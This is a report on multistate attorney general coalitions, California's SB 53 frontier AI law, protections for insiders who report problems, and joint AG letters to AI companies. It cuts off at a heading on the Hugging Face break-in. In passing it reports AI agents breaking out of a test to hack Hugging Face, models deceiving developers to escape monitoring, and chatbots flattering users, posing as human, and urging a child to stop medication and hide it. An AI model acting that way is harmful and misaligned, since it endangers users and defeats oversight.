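# Multistate attorney general coalitions and insider warnings about AI companies

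## State attorneys general and the limits of California's frontier AI law

Each US state has an attorney general (AG), its chief legal officer, who can investigate and sue companies on behalf of the state's residents. AGs often pursue the same company together as a multistate coalition, and since 2025 such coalitions have scrutinized artificial intelligence (AI) developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It protects certain employees of AI companies who report dangers or violations to California's AG, but it caps the penalty the AG can seek at $1 million per violation. The value of an insider's report may therefore depend on how it can be used under other laws and by other states.

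### The office and its powers

A state attorney general (AG) is the state government's lawyer and also represents the public interest. *What Attorneys General Do*, a guide from the National Association of Attorneys General, describes work that includes legal opinions for state agencies, criminal appeals, and civil suits in the state's name. Voters elect the AG in 43 states, according to Wikipedia's *State attorney general*, so most AGs have a political base separate from the governor's.

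Much of an AG's power over companies comes from the state's consumer protection statute. According to NCLC's *Unfair, Deceptive and Abusive Practices (UDAP)*, every state broadly prohibits deceptive business practices, many also prohibit unfair or unconscionable ones, and a few prohibit abusive ones. Because these prohibitions are general, an AG who thinks an AI company misled the public about a product's safety can act without waiting for the legislature to pass an AI law. However, coverage and remedies differ from state to state, and conduct that is plainly unlawful in one state may be open to dispute in another.

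A case usually begins before any lawsuit is filed. Most AGs can issue an investigative subpoena, which some states call a civil investigative demand, and many can use it to require documents, written answers and sworn statements. Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General*, a law school text, lists this among the powers that most civil litigants lack.

If the AG finds a violation, the company may settle. Stempson (2018), in *Consumer Protection*, a chapter of NAAG's handbook on the office, describes two common forms of settlement. In an assurance of voluntary compliance, the company makes promises and the AG files no complaint. Breaking those promises typically counts as initial proof that the company violated the consumer law. In a consent judgment, the AG files a complaint and the court enters the settlement as its own order, so a later breach can lead to contempt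 proceedings. An AG who litigates instead can seek remedies including injunctions, civil penalties and repayment to consumers, according to NAAG's *Consumer Protection 101*. The AG sues on behalf of the state and does not represent individual consumers.

These powers are broad, but the offices that hold them are often small. According to Stempson, state consumer protection divisions have from two to 45 staff. A division of two cannot easily read through a large technology company's internal records, which is one reason AGs work together.

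### Coalitions without a common authority

A multistate coalition is an arrangement among separate governments, with no legal powers of its own and no official minimum size. In consumer cases, according to Stempson, a few lead states and an executive committee do most of the work. Each AG still applies their own state's statute and normally goes to that state's courts. If 40 AGs settle with one company, NAAG explains, there are 40 settlement agreements, unless a federal claim gives the states a reason to file together in federal court.

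Each state also controls its own participation, but not that of other states. Kelley Drye's *Attorneys General Revisit the State of Multistates* (2022), a law firm's account of a NAAG conference, notes that a state can enter or leave an investigation at any time. Jim Tierney, a former AG of Maine, recalled pulling the state out of coalitions that he disagreed with or that he thought did too little for the most vulnerable. Other AGs have left to negotiate their own settlements or to sue separately, and some have sued while remaining in the group. At the same conference, Brian Frosh, then AG of Maryland, called coalitions a "force multiplier" for offices with limited resources. A company facing a coalition therefore has many opponents who share their work, but it can also look for states that would settle for less.

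NAAG's *Multistate Consumer Protection Actions* dates the modern history of these actions to a settlement with General Motors in the late 1970s. Cases over health claims in food advertising followed, and in 1998 the tobacco industry reached a settlement with 46 states that has cost it more than $200 billion and restricted its marketing to young people. By 2021 the states were concluding about 25 to 35 multistate consumer settlements a year. The tobacco settlement is a poor guide to what a typical coalition can win, because the states combined consumer protection claims with antitrust claims and demands for repayment of Medicaid spending on sick smokers. A coalition relying on consumer statutes alone would have a much narrower case.

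### What SB 53 requires

Tobacco is also part of the history of California's law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, and asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement. Their June 2025 report cited tobacco companies that had hidden their own research on smoking and cancer, and recommended that AI developers disclose what they know about the risks of their models. Wiener based SB 53 on that advice, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

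The approach is called "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims (Ziosi 2026, *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer). New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

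California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The act concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

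A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures its unreleased models and responds to incidents. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report summarizing its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

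All frontier developers, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights, tampering with them, or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

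In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, in California's view, the episode did not reach SB 53's reporting threshold. The following month OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

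### Who can report, and to whom

Such gaps make insiders important. SB 53 has no systematic means of checking compliance, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, so enforcement has to start from press reports, whistleblower tips or the AG's own suspicions. Outsiders can notice when a document is missing. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported the bill, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). OpenAI had disputed an earlier accusation that it broke the law (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026). But an outsider who reads a published assessment can rarely tell whether the company did the tests it describes.

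The act's special protections apply only to a "covered employee", meaning one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against these employees for reporting to California's AG, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It also may not use a contract to prevent such reports. The act does not list any other state's AG as a recipient, and separate provisions govern whether California's AG may share a report with others.

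The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

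Other employees are still protected by California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of unlawful conduct. An engineer outside the safety team who learns that the company has broken its framework can rely on that law, but has a weaker claim to protection when reporting a danger that violates no rule. The final amendments also removed contractors from the special protections, including outside testers and auditors, who may know a model's dangers as well as any employee. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argued that such late changes left the protections far weaker than the state advertised.

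### The penalty and its ceiling

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty for four kinds of breach:

- failing to publish or transmit a document that the act requires, in compliant form
- making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its own compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith
- failing to report an incident as required
- failing to comply with its own frontier AI framework

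The civil penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only California's attorney general can sue for it. It does not cover retaliation against an employee, and it does not apply to smaller frontier developers, even though they have some of the same duties. Companies write their own frameworks and the act sets no particular safety standard for them, so a company that promises less has fewer commitments it can be penalized for breaking.

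Amendments made on September 5, 2025, days before the legislature finished its work, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, attributes these changes to efforts to meet opponents' concerns. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected that $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked that companies get at least 60 days to correct a violation. The objection has some force for minor lapses, but the act already ties the amount to severity. For the gravest violations, the cap stops the penalty from rising with the harm or the size of the company.

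For a hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, $1 million is roughly ten and a half minutes of sales.

In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Later that month he signed further AI bills (Governor of California, 2026, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger*). The $1 million ceiling comes from the act as signed in 2025.

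### Four kinds of leverage

Financial penalties are only one source of leverage over a company's conduct, and the penalty for a single violation of SB 53 provides little. Consumer protection statutes usually carry a penalty for each violation too, and each attorney general in a coalition can enforce their own state's statute.

A court order can matter more than a fine because it can require a company to stop a practice or submit to monitoring. SB 1047 would have let the AG seek injunctions, but SB 53's enforcement section provides only for a civil penalty. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, so California's AG could still act without other states and seek an order under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

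SB 53 lets companies write and redact the documents it requires them to publish, but an attorney general's investigative subpoena can reach internal messages and test results that a company never meant to release. Insiders are especially useful here because they can tell an attorney general which documents exist and what to ask for.

Attorneys general (AGs) can use publicity to pressure a company without proving a violation or going before a judge. Stempson lists a case's "beneficial publicity" among the factors that AG offices consider when setting priorities. In 2021 Facebook dropped its plan for a children's version of Instagram after AGs sent it a joint letter, although federal officials were also pressing the company. However, a company willing to endure the criticism can ignore a letter, which it cannot do with a subpoena or an injunction.

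Within the limits of California law, the state's attorney general can already seek money and court orders against an AI company, compel disclosure and publicize its conduct. The question is how much other states can add to each of these once an insider has come forward, and whether that is enough to make up for a penalty that the largest developers can easily afford.

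## Passing an insider's report from one state to others

Other states can act on an insider's report to California only if its contents reach them. This can happen in four main ways. California's AG can share the report, normally under a confidentiality agreement. The employee can report to several AGs directly. A news outlet can publish leaked material, which any AG can read. Or California can pass on only a lead, and the other states can then demand documents from the company.

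### When California shares the report

The text of SB 53 that the California Legislature passed lets the AG send a covered employee's report to "the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government, or appropriate state agencies". Other states' AGs are not on that list unless they count as "appropriate state agencies", which would be a stretch. California's public records law has defined a "state agency" as a California body, as DMHC's *California Public Records Act* (2004), a state health regulator's copy of the law, shows. That definition does not govern SB 53, but it suggests how the legislature normally uses the phrase. However, SB 53 provides only that the AG "may" send reports to the listed recipients, and does not forbid sending them to anyone else. A cautious office would still treat the list as complete.

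Before sending a report, the AG must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The act does not list the employee's identity here, so at this step it protects the company's secrets more explicitly than the person who reported it. A later provision, on the AG's annual summary, does protect the employee's identity.

California law is much clearer about evidence that the state obtains by subpoena. Public.Law's *Government Code section 11181* allows a department head to give such evidence to a prosecuting attorney of "any other state" who is responsible for investigating the same unlawful activity, or to an agency that enforces related laws. The recipient must agree to keep it confidential to the extent that California's rules require. A companion provision in FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* lets agencies from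 other states assist a California investigation at the AG's request and receive documents on the same condition. An officer who divulges private business information outside these exceptions commits a misdemeanor, according to Public.Law's *Government Code section 11183*.

Under these rules, California's AG can avoid the doubt about SB 53 by using the insider's report to draft a subpoena for the company's own test records. The AG can then share those records with other states and keep the employee's report in California. This takes longer than sharing the report, and the company may fight the subpoena in court.

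SB 53 also lets covered employees report by telephone through the AG's existing whistleblower hotline. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7* requires the AG to refer calls to "the appropriate government authority", a phrase that is not expressly limited to California. The AG and the receiving agency must keep the caller's identity confidential during the "initial review", but the section does not define how long that lasts. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticizes the law for not requiring anonymity or confidentiality when employees report to outside authorities. The hotline rule is a partial exception, but its confidentiality protection may end just as a multistate investigation begins.

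### What a common-interest agreement does

Lawyers who show a privileged document to outsiders can lose the right to withhold it from everyone else. AGs try to prevent this with common-interest agreements, under which they share evidence and legal analysis on a matter they are all pursuing and keep the material confidential. A spokesman for New York's AG told The Washington Times (2016) that such agreements were "routine practice during a multistate investigation".

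New Mexico Department of Justice's *Common Interest Agreement* shows what one contains. Drawn up in February 2025, it names 14 states, including California, that were preparing legal challenges to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the federal cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk. The target was part of the federal government and not a company, but AGs investigating an AI developer could use much the same terms:

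- A party may show shared material to its own staff and experts, and to anyone else only if every party consents in advance.
- A party may use the material for law enforcement, including at trial, if this does not endanger a privilege or conflict with a court order, the law or its other agreements.
- A party that receives a public records request for the material must immediately notify the others in writing, so that they can object.
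- A party can withdraw on 30 days' notice, but must continue to protect what it has already received.
- No party has to share anything.

Such an agreement has two weaknesses for an insider. First, it can include many people, since the parties need not all be AGs. The 14 states' agreement included a private group, the State Democracy Defenders Fund, and New Mexico made a similar agreement with a watchdog group and two law firms. Second, such an agreement protects the parties more than their sources. If one party discloses material to the wrong person, the agreement treats the disclosure as inadvertent and lets the other parties seek legal relief, but it offers no remedy to an employee whose name is revealed.

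The agreement also cannot override a state's public records law. A California statute partly addresses this problem by letting the state give an exempt record to another governmental agency without losing the exemption, if that agency agrees to treat the record as confidential (Counsel Stack, *California § 7921.505*). This protects California's copy, but the receiving state's law governs the copy it receives.

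### How a receiving state can expose the source

SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, but that exemption does not bind an attorney general's office in Vermont or Minnesota. If someone requests the report from one of those offices, that state's own law determines whether the office must release it, and courts have differed over how much attorneys general can withhold.

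In *Energy & Environment Legal Institute v. The Attorney General of Vermont*, decided by Vermont Superior Court in July 2017, an advocacy group sought records about a climate agreement between several AGs. It asked for their requests to share records and the replies, but not for the evidence they had exchanged. Vermont's AG claimed that all of the requested records were exempt. The judge rejected this claim, noting that Vermont had not recognized a common-interest privilege and that, even if it had, the doctrine would protect only communications that were already privileged. The AG had to release whatever was not confidential or privileged and list the rest. The agreement stated that it did not limit the states' disclosure laws.

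A later Vermont case went better for the AGs. The trial court ordered the state to hand over seven common-interest agreements but let it withhold related communications as attorney work product, meaning material that lawyers prepare for litigation, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The state's highest court affirmed this protection in 2023, according to the database's entry for *Energy Policy Advocates v. Attorney General's Office*.

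Minnesota's Court of Appeals held that the common-interest doctrine was not valid in the state. Legal Newsline's *MN appeals court says AG must hand over outside communications* reported the ruling as a defeat for the AG's attempt to withhold communications with other states. In September 2022 the Minnesota Supreme Court overruled the Court of Appeals in the same case and formally recognized the doctrine, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Energy Policy Advocates v. Ellison*. An AG who sent evidence to Minnesota between the two rulings could not have been sure that it would stay confidential.

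The decisions in favor of the AGs may also help an insider less than they seem to, because they concern communications between government lawyers. An insider's report is the employee's own account, perhaps with company documents attached, and emailing it from one AG to another does not make it a lawyer's work. The receiving office might need a different exemption to withhold the report, such as one for investigative records, and these exemptions vary between states.

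Even when most offices refuse a records request, a release by one of them can make a coalition's planning public. Several AGs planned lawsuits against the Trump administration before it took office. Kiowa County Press' *AGs conceal records tied to longstanding plans to sue Trump* reports that AGs withheld thousands of emails, and that California's AG denied a request for records of this planning, saying their release "would not be in the public interest". Yet *Records Reveal How Democrat AGs Collaborated on Anti-Trump Legal Strategy Before Inauguration* (Lucas, 2025) uses released records to describe the planning, including the wording of a common-interest agreement.

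Redaction reduces the danger. When the Vermont Attorney General's Office (2023) answered one request, it removed phone numbers from two records and legally protected information from a third. But deleting a name may not be enough to hide an AI safety researcher's identity. If the report describes a meeting that only five people attended, the company can work out who wrote it. California would do better to remove such details before sending the report than to rely on another state to find them later.

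### When the employee tells several attorneys general

An employee who does not want to depend on California can contact other AGs directly, but SB 53's special protection does not cover a report to another state's AG, such as New York's. The act protects reports to "the Attorney General" and to federal authorities. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* found it unclear whether "the Attorney General" meant California's AG or the US one. The rest of the act points to California's, since it has "the Attorney General" sue for penalties and report to the state legislature, and CEB's legal guide *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) reads it the same way. The US AG would count as a federal authority in any case.

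California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, fills part of the gap. In FindLaw's copy, the section prohibits retaliation for disclosing information to "a government or law enforcement agency". It does not expressly require the agency to be in California or to have the power to enforce the law in question. A company could argue that the legislature meant only California and federal agencies, but the plain wording favors an employee who reports to New York. SB 53 also bars developers from using contracts to prevent covered employees from making disclosures that section 1102.5 protects, so a nondisclosure agreement should not block such a report.

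Section 1102.5 still requires reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, so a danger alone is not enough. An engineer who believes that a model could help someone build a weapon is safer reporting to New York if they can also identify a commitment in the safety framework that the company failed to keep.

In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that section 1102.5 protects employees who report a violation to an employer that already knows about it, according to Perkins Coie's *California Supreme Court Broadens Whistleblower Protections* (2023). The same reasoning would help an employee who reports to one attorney general what another already knows.

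Trade secrets are a greater risk. Section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information, and a developer may claim that its test results and training methods are trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 shields people from liability under trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official solely to report a suspected violation of law. This immunity covers a report to any state's AG, but it does not expressly prevent the company from firing the employee. An employer that retaliates unlawfully faces a civil penalty of up to $10,000 under section 1102.5, payable to the employee, who can also sue.

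New York's whistleblower law, Labor Law section 740, is broader. According to the text on FindLaw, it covers reports to any federal, state or local law enforcement agency, and protects independent contractors and former employees as well as current ones. It also covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even when no law has been broken. The employee must normally try to alert a supervisor first and give the company a reasonable chance to correct the problem. Exceptions include imminent and serious danger and cases where the employee reasonably believes the company would destroy evidence. A court can order reinstatement, back pay and, for willful violations, punitive damages.

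Section 740 probably would not protect someone who works in San Francisco. New York courts have refused to apply other parts of the state's labor law to work done elsewhere. In *Rodriguez v. KGA Inc* (2017), New York's Appellate Division rejected wage claims for work done entirely outside the state. In another decision, available on FindLaw, an employee named Lee reported to managers in New York, served clients who were mostly there, and visited two or three times a year. The court still rejected Lee's claim under section 215 of the Labor Law because Lee had done almost all the work elsewhere. Neither case concerned section 740, but they suggest that it is most useful to employees in a developer's New York office. A colleague in California would have to rely mainly on section 1102.5.

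Reporting to several AGs also creates several files, each under a different records law and without SB 53's exemption, so each report adds to the employee's risk. An office that receives a technical warning from a stranger may do nothing with it, particularly if no one on staff understands AI.

### When the press publishes first

When the press publishes an insider's report, every AG can read it at the same time, and none needs permission to act on it. AGs learned of Meta's internal chatbot rules this way when the rules leaked in 2025. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave documents to the press as well as to the authorities.

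Leaking to the press is the most dangerous choice for the employee. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even where there may be imminent danger. Section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 protect disclosures to public authorities and certain people within the company, but not to newspapers. The federal trade secret immunity does not cover giving documents to a journalist. An employee who has already reported to California's AG keeps the protection for that report, but the company can still punish the leak.

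AGs may also get less from a leak to the press than from a report. Journalists print what will interest readers, and may leave out the dates and technical details needed to prove a violation. To protect their source, they may also refuse to hand over the original documents. An AG who wants to use the material in court will probably have to subpoena it from the company, which by then will have had time to prepare its defense.

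### When California passes on only a lead

California's AG could instead tell colleagues what to look for, without giving them the report or the employee's name. For example, the AG might simply suggest asking a developer for its cybersecurity tests from a certain month. AGs have regular opportunities for such conversations because, according to NAAG, they often form working groups on a particular company or industry.

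If the AG gives other states a general tip instead of a copy of the insider's report, they use their own subpoena powers to collect the company's records. A records request to those states cannot uncover the report, because they do not have it. SB 53 does not say whether the AG may pass on a tip drawn from an employee's report. A tip is easier to defend than a copy, but it still reveals some of what the employee said in confidence.

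The subpoena itself can expose the employee. If it demands a document by its exact title and only six people had access to that document, the company will suspect those six. LawAI warns that companies can probably identify people who use their anonymous internal channels, and that SB 53 does not explicitly bar them from trying. A broader request hides the source better, but the company can object that it is too burdensome or respond with more files than a small office can read.

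A lead may also contain too little information to act on. The receiving AG must have a legal basis in their own state to investigate, and a company that suspects a fishing expedition may challenge the subpoena. States can save some effort by sharing the work. *Letter Agreement Between a Group of Investigating States and a Producing Party*, a model document for merger reviews, has the company produce its files to one "liaison state" on behalf of the group, but the company has to agree to this.

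Even so, passing on a lead is probably best in most cases. It exposes the insider less than sharing the full report does, and it can produce evidence more useful in court than an account from someone the AG cannot name. Sharing the full report makes more sense when other states need the insider's explanation to understand the documents, or when there is no time to wait for a subpoena.

### What the public will learn

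Because SB 53 keeps employee reports out of California's public records, people outside the AG's office may not know how often insiders come forward. Starting in January 2027, the AG must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the covered employee reports the office has reviewed since the previous summary. The summary must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality, a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything that state or federal law prohibits disclosing.

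The AG does not have to include reports that the office has received but not yet reviewed. The act also does not require the AG to name the companies the reports concerned, or to disclose whether the office investigated or whether other states received the information. Naming a type of risk could reveal the company, because the act covers so few. In January 2026 LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. The summary may show whether insiders are using the law at all, but other AGs will probably find little in it to investigate.

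### Choices for the employee and the receiving office

| Who decides | Choice | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Report only to California's AG | SB 53's protections and its public records exemption apply | Other states may never hear of the problem |
| Employee | Also report to other AGs | Does not depend on California to share | Weaker protection if the report concerns a danger but no violation of law |
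| Employee | Go to the press | Reaches every AG at once | Little or no protection from retaliation |
| Receiving AG | Accept a copy of the report | Gets the insider's full explanation | A records request may expose the source |
| Receiving AG | Accept only a lead and issue a subpoena | Gets the company's own records | Delay, a court challenge, or a request so specific that it identifies the source |

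## Joint letters to AI companies in 2025 and 2026

When attorneys general in several states learn of a problem at a company, the quickest step they can take together is to write to the company. Coalitions sent several joint letters to AI developers in 2025 and 2026. The letters from August 2025 and August 2026 relied partly on information leaked from inside a company, so they are the closest precedents for an insider's warning.

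### How attorneys general write a joint letter

One or more states sponsor and draft the letter, then invite the others to sign, often through NAAG. NAAG also organizes calls about the draft and collects signatures but, as Kelley Drye explains, does not write the text. If a bipartisan group of at least 36 AGs signs, the letter can go out on NAAG's letterhead.

Under NAAG's *Sign on Letter Process* (2025), attorney general offices can follow the number of signatures on a password-protected page until a deadline. If fewer than 36 states sign, NAAG returns the letter to its sponsors with the signatures it has collected.

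Any change to a circulating letter voids all signatures collected so far and requires a new circulation (NAAG, 2026). A sponsor who learns something new must therefore leave it out or start again. The threshold also favors subjects on which both parties agree, such as child safety.

NAAG sends the draft letter to every AG, staff with authority to sign, and any other staff an office adds to the mailing list. Quoting a confidential employee report in the draft would multiply the risk of exposing the source through public records requests, so sponsors who want to protect a source can quote only what is already public.

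### What a letter does in law

A letter compels nothing. NAAG lists "recommendations or requests to industry groups or companies" among the uses of its policy letters.

A letter's legal value is mainly as notice, or proof that someone told the company about a problem. Many claims depend on what a company knew, and some consumer protection statutes reserve civil penalties, or the largest ones, for willful violations. A company that changes nothing after dozens of AGs have warned it will find it harder to claim it didn't know. Two state lawsuits from 2026 include allegations of this kind. Kentucky Attorney General (2026) accuses Character Technologies, the maker of the chatbot service Character.AI, of releasing a product that it "knew or should have known" could produce harmful content. Florida accuses OpenAI of disregarding repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company, according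 to PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*.

A letter is evidence of what the company knew only from the day it arrived, so it does not help with earlier conduct. It also covers only what the AGs described, so a general warning not to harm children is weaker evidence than a description of a specific fault in a specific product. AGs can also prove knowledge in other ways. Kentucky's complaint cites the founders' experience in the industry and Google's refusal to release similar models because of the same risks.

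A letter can also help preserve evidence. Courts can penalize a party for destroying relevant material (spoliation) once it should expect a lawsuit, and a company that has received a letter threatening legal action cannot easily claim it didn't expect one. This matters to an insider whose account depends on emails or test logs that the company could otherwise delete.

The three letters differ in how much they ask and of whom:

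| | August 25, 2025 | December 9, 2025 | August 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signers | 44 AGs (42 states, 2 territories) | 42 AGs (38 states, 3 territories and Washington, D.C.) | 15 AGs (all states) |
| Lead states | Illinois, North Carolina, South Carolina, Tennessee | Massachusetts, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, West Virginia | Iowa |
| Recipients | 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI | The same 13 companies | OpenAI |
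| Main request | Put children's safety first | Adopt 16 safeguards | Preserve evidence, protect employees who report problems, and stop certain tests |
| Deadline | None | January 16, 2026 | No date, but "immediate" action |

### Meta's leaked chatbot rules and the August 2025 letter

On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It defined what staff and contractors should accept from Meta's chatbots when building and training them. Reuters reported that the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". One example of acceptable output praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old, although the rules forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Other passages permitted false medical information and arguments that demeaned people because of their race. According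 to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages about children erroneous and said the company had removed them. Meta did so after Reuters sent questions but before the story appeared. Stone said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and the company declined to provide the updated rules.

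Within eleven days of the story, 44 attorneys general had signed a letter about it, which NAAG (2025) sent to the chief executives of the 13 companies. The attorneys general quoted the rule on romantic role-play and wrote that such conduct appeared to break their criminal laws. They added that many of them had written to Meta in May about chatbots with celebrity personas that exposed children to sexual content. They also cited two private lawsuits, one alleging that a chatbot had steered a teenager toward suicide and the other that a chatbot had hinted that a teenager should kill his parents.

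The attorneys general wrote angrily but asked for very little. They told the companies to "err on the side of child safety, always" and warned them that they would answer for knowingly harming children, but did not list specific changes or request a reply. In a footnote, they said the letter did not cover Meta's rules on false and demeaning content, which many of them planned to address separately.

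404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* reports that Replika, which offers companion chatbots, told the outlet it shared the AGs' commitment to protecting children and had designed its product only for adults. Meta did not immediately respond.

The episode is the best available test of how fast a leak can prompt a coalition to act. This leak was easy to act on because anyone could understand the rules without technical training, and Meta had admitted that they were real. The rules also showed a decision by the company's own staff, which is harder to excuse than a malfunction. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general and one of the four sponsors, made this point in his office's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025). He said that an algorithm that goes astray can be fixed, but here people running a company had adopted guidelines that "affirmatively authorize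 grooming".

The 11 days of August 2025 are closer to a best case than a normal one, because an insider at a frontier developer will rarely have material like this. If an employee told California's AG that the company had skipped a test of whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, the report would be technical, the company might dispute it, and other AGs could not quote it while it remained confidential. They also could not count on the bipartisan revulsion that sexualized chats with children provoke.

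The letter was also much more useful against Meta than against the other recipients. Most of them learned only that attorneys general strongly objected to another company's rules. That gave them some notice of how attorneys general read the law, but it does not show that any of them knew of a fault in its own chatbot.

### The December 2025 letter on sycophantic and delusional outputs

In a December letter to the same companies, state attorneys general (2025) were far more specific, describing two faults in chatbots. A sycophantic model "single-mindedly pursues human approval", for example by flattering users or encouraging their anger. A delusional output is false or likely to mislead, as when the chatbot presents itself as human.

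This time the AGs cited press reports and a court order rather than quoting internal documents. These sources concerned six deaths, including the suicides of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 16-year-old in California, as well as cases of poisoning and psychosis. The AGs took other examples from an advocacy group's study of Character.AI, including a chatbot telling a child to stop taking prescribed medication and hide this from their parents. Many of the offices had also received complaints directly.

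The AGs also argued in the letter that training can teach chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. The AGs supported this argument with academic research and with OpenAI's own May 2025 account of how one of its models had become too sycophantic. Citing that account helps establish that OpenAI knew of the problem before the AGs wrote to it.

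The attorneys general then listed the laws the companies might be breaking, including duties to warn users of risks, bans on unfair and deceptive practices, and children's privacy rules. They also raised possible criminal liability, since encouraging someone to commit a crime is itself a crime in many states.

The AGs asked companies to adopt 16 safeguards, including testing models for these faults before release, showing permanent on-screen warnings, recalling products they could not make safe, and publishing their response times for dangerous outputs. The AGs also asked them to separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue, and to name executives responsible for sycophantic and delusional outputs.

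In item 8 of the letter, the attorneys general asked companies to submit their models to independent audits that state and federal regulators could review. They also wanted academics and civil society groups to be free to test models before release and publish the results without the company's approval. These requests go beyond SB 53, which lost its audit requirement three months earlier.

It also calls for protection of employees who raise concerns, though in less detail. Item 13 covers "employees or contractors who raise concerns about AI sycophancy and delusions", whereas SB 53's special protections leave out contractors. The item lists only two measures: creating a complaints channel for users and making existing protections simpler and clearer. Neither prohibits retaliation, and the item would not cover an employee worried about cyberattacks or weapons.

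The attorneys general asked the companies to confirm by January 16, 2026 that they would adopt the safeguards, and to schedule meetings with Pennsylvania and New Jersey, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). *Tech Companies Should Curb ‘Sycophantic and Delusional’ AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say* (Friedman, 2025) reported that OpenAI was reviewing the letter, Microsoft declined to comment, and Google and Character Technologies did not respond.

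This letter gives stronger notice than the August one because it identifies a fault, a cause and a remedy. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird described it as "putting the A.I. giants on notice" in her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025). The letter's weakness is its definition of a delusional output. Every chatbot makes false statements, so a company could reply that the attorneys general had objected to chatbots in general.

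Nine states that signed the August letter did not sign the December one, including California, home to most of the recipients, and Tennessee and North Carolina, two of the August sponsors. States that did not sign could still act on their own. Kansas signed neither letter, but six days after the December one it sent AI developers its own letter threatening civil and criminal liability, according to the Kansas Attorney General's *Kobach Confronts Big Tech's AI Companion Chatbots* (2025).

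### The Hugging Face break-in and the August 2026 letter

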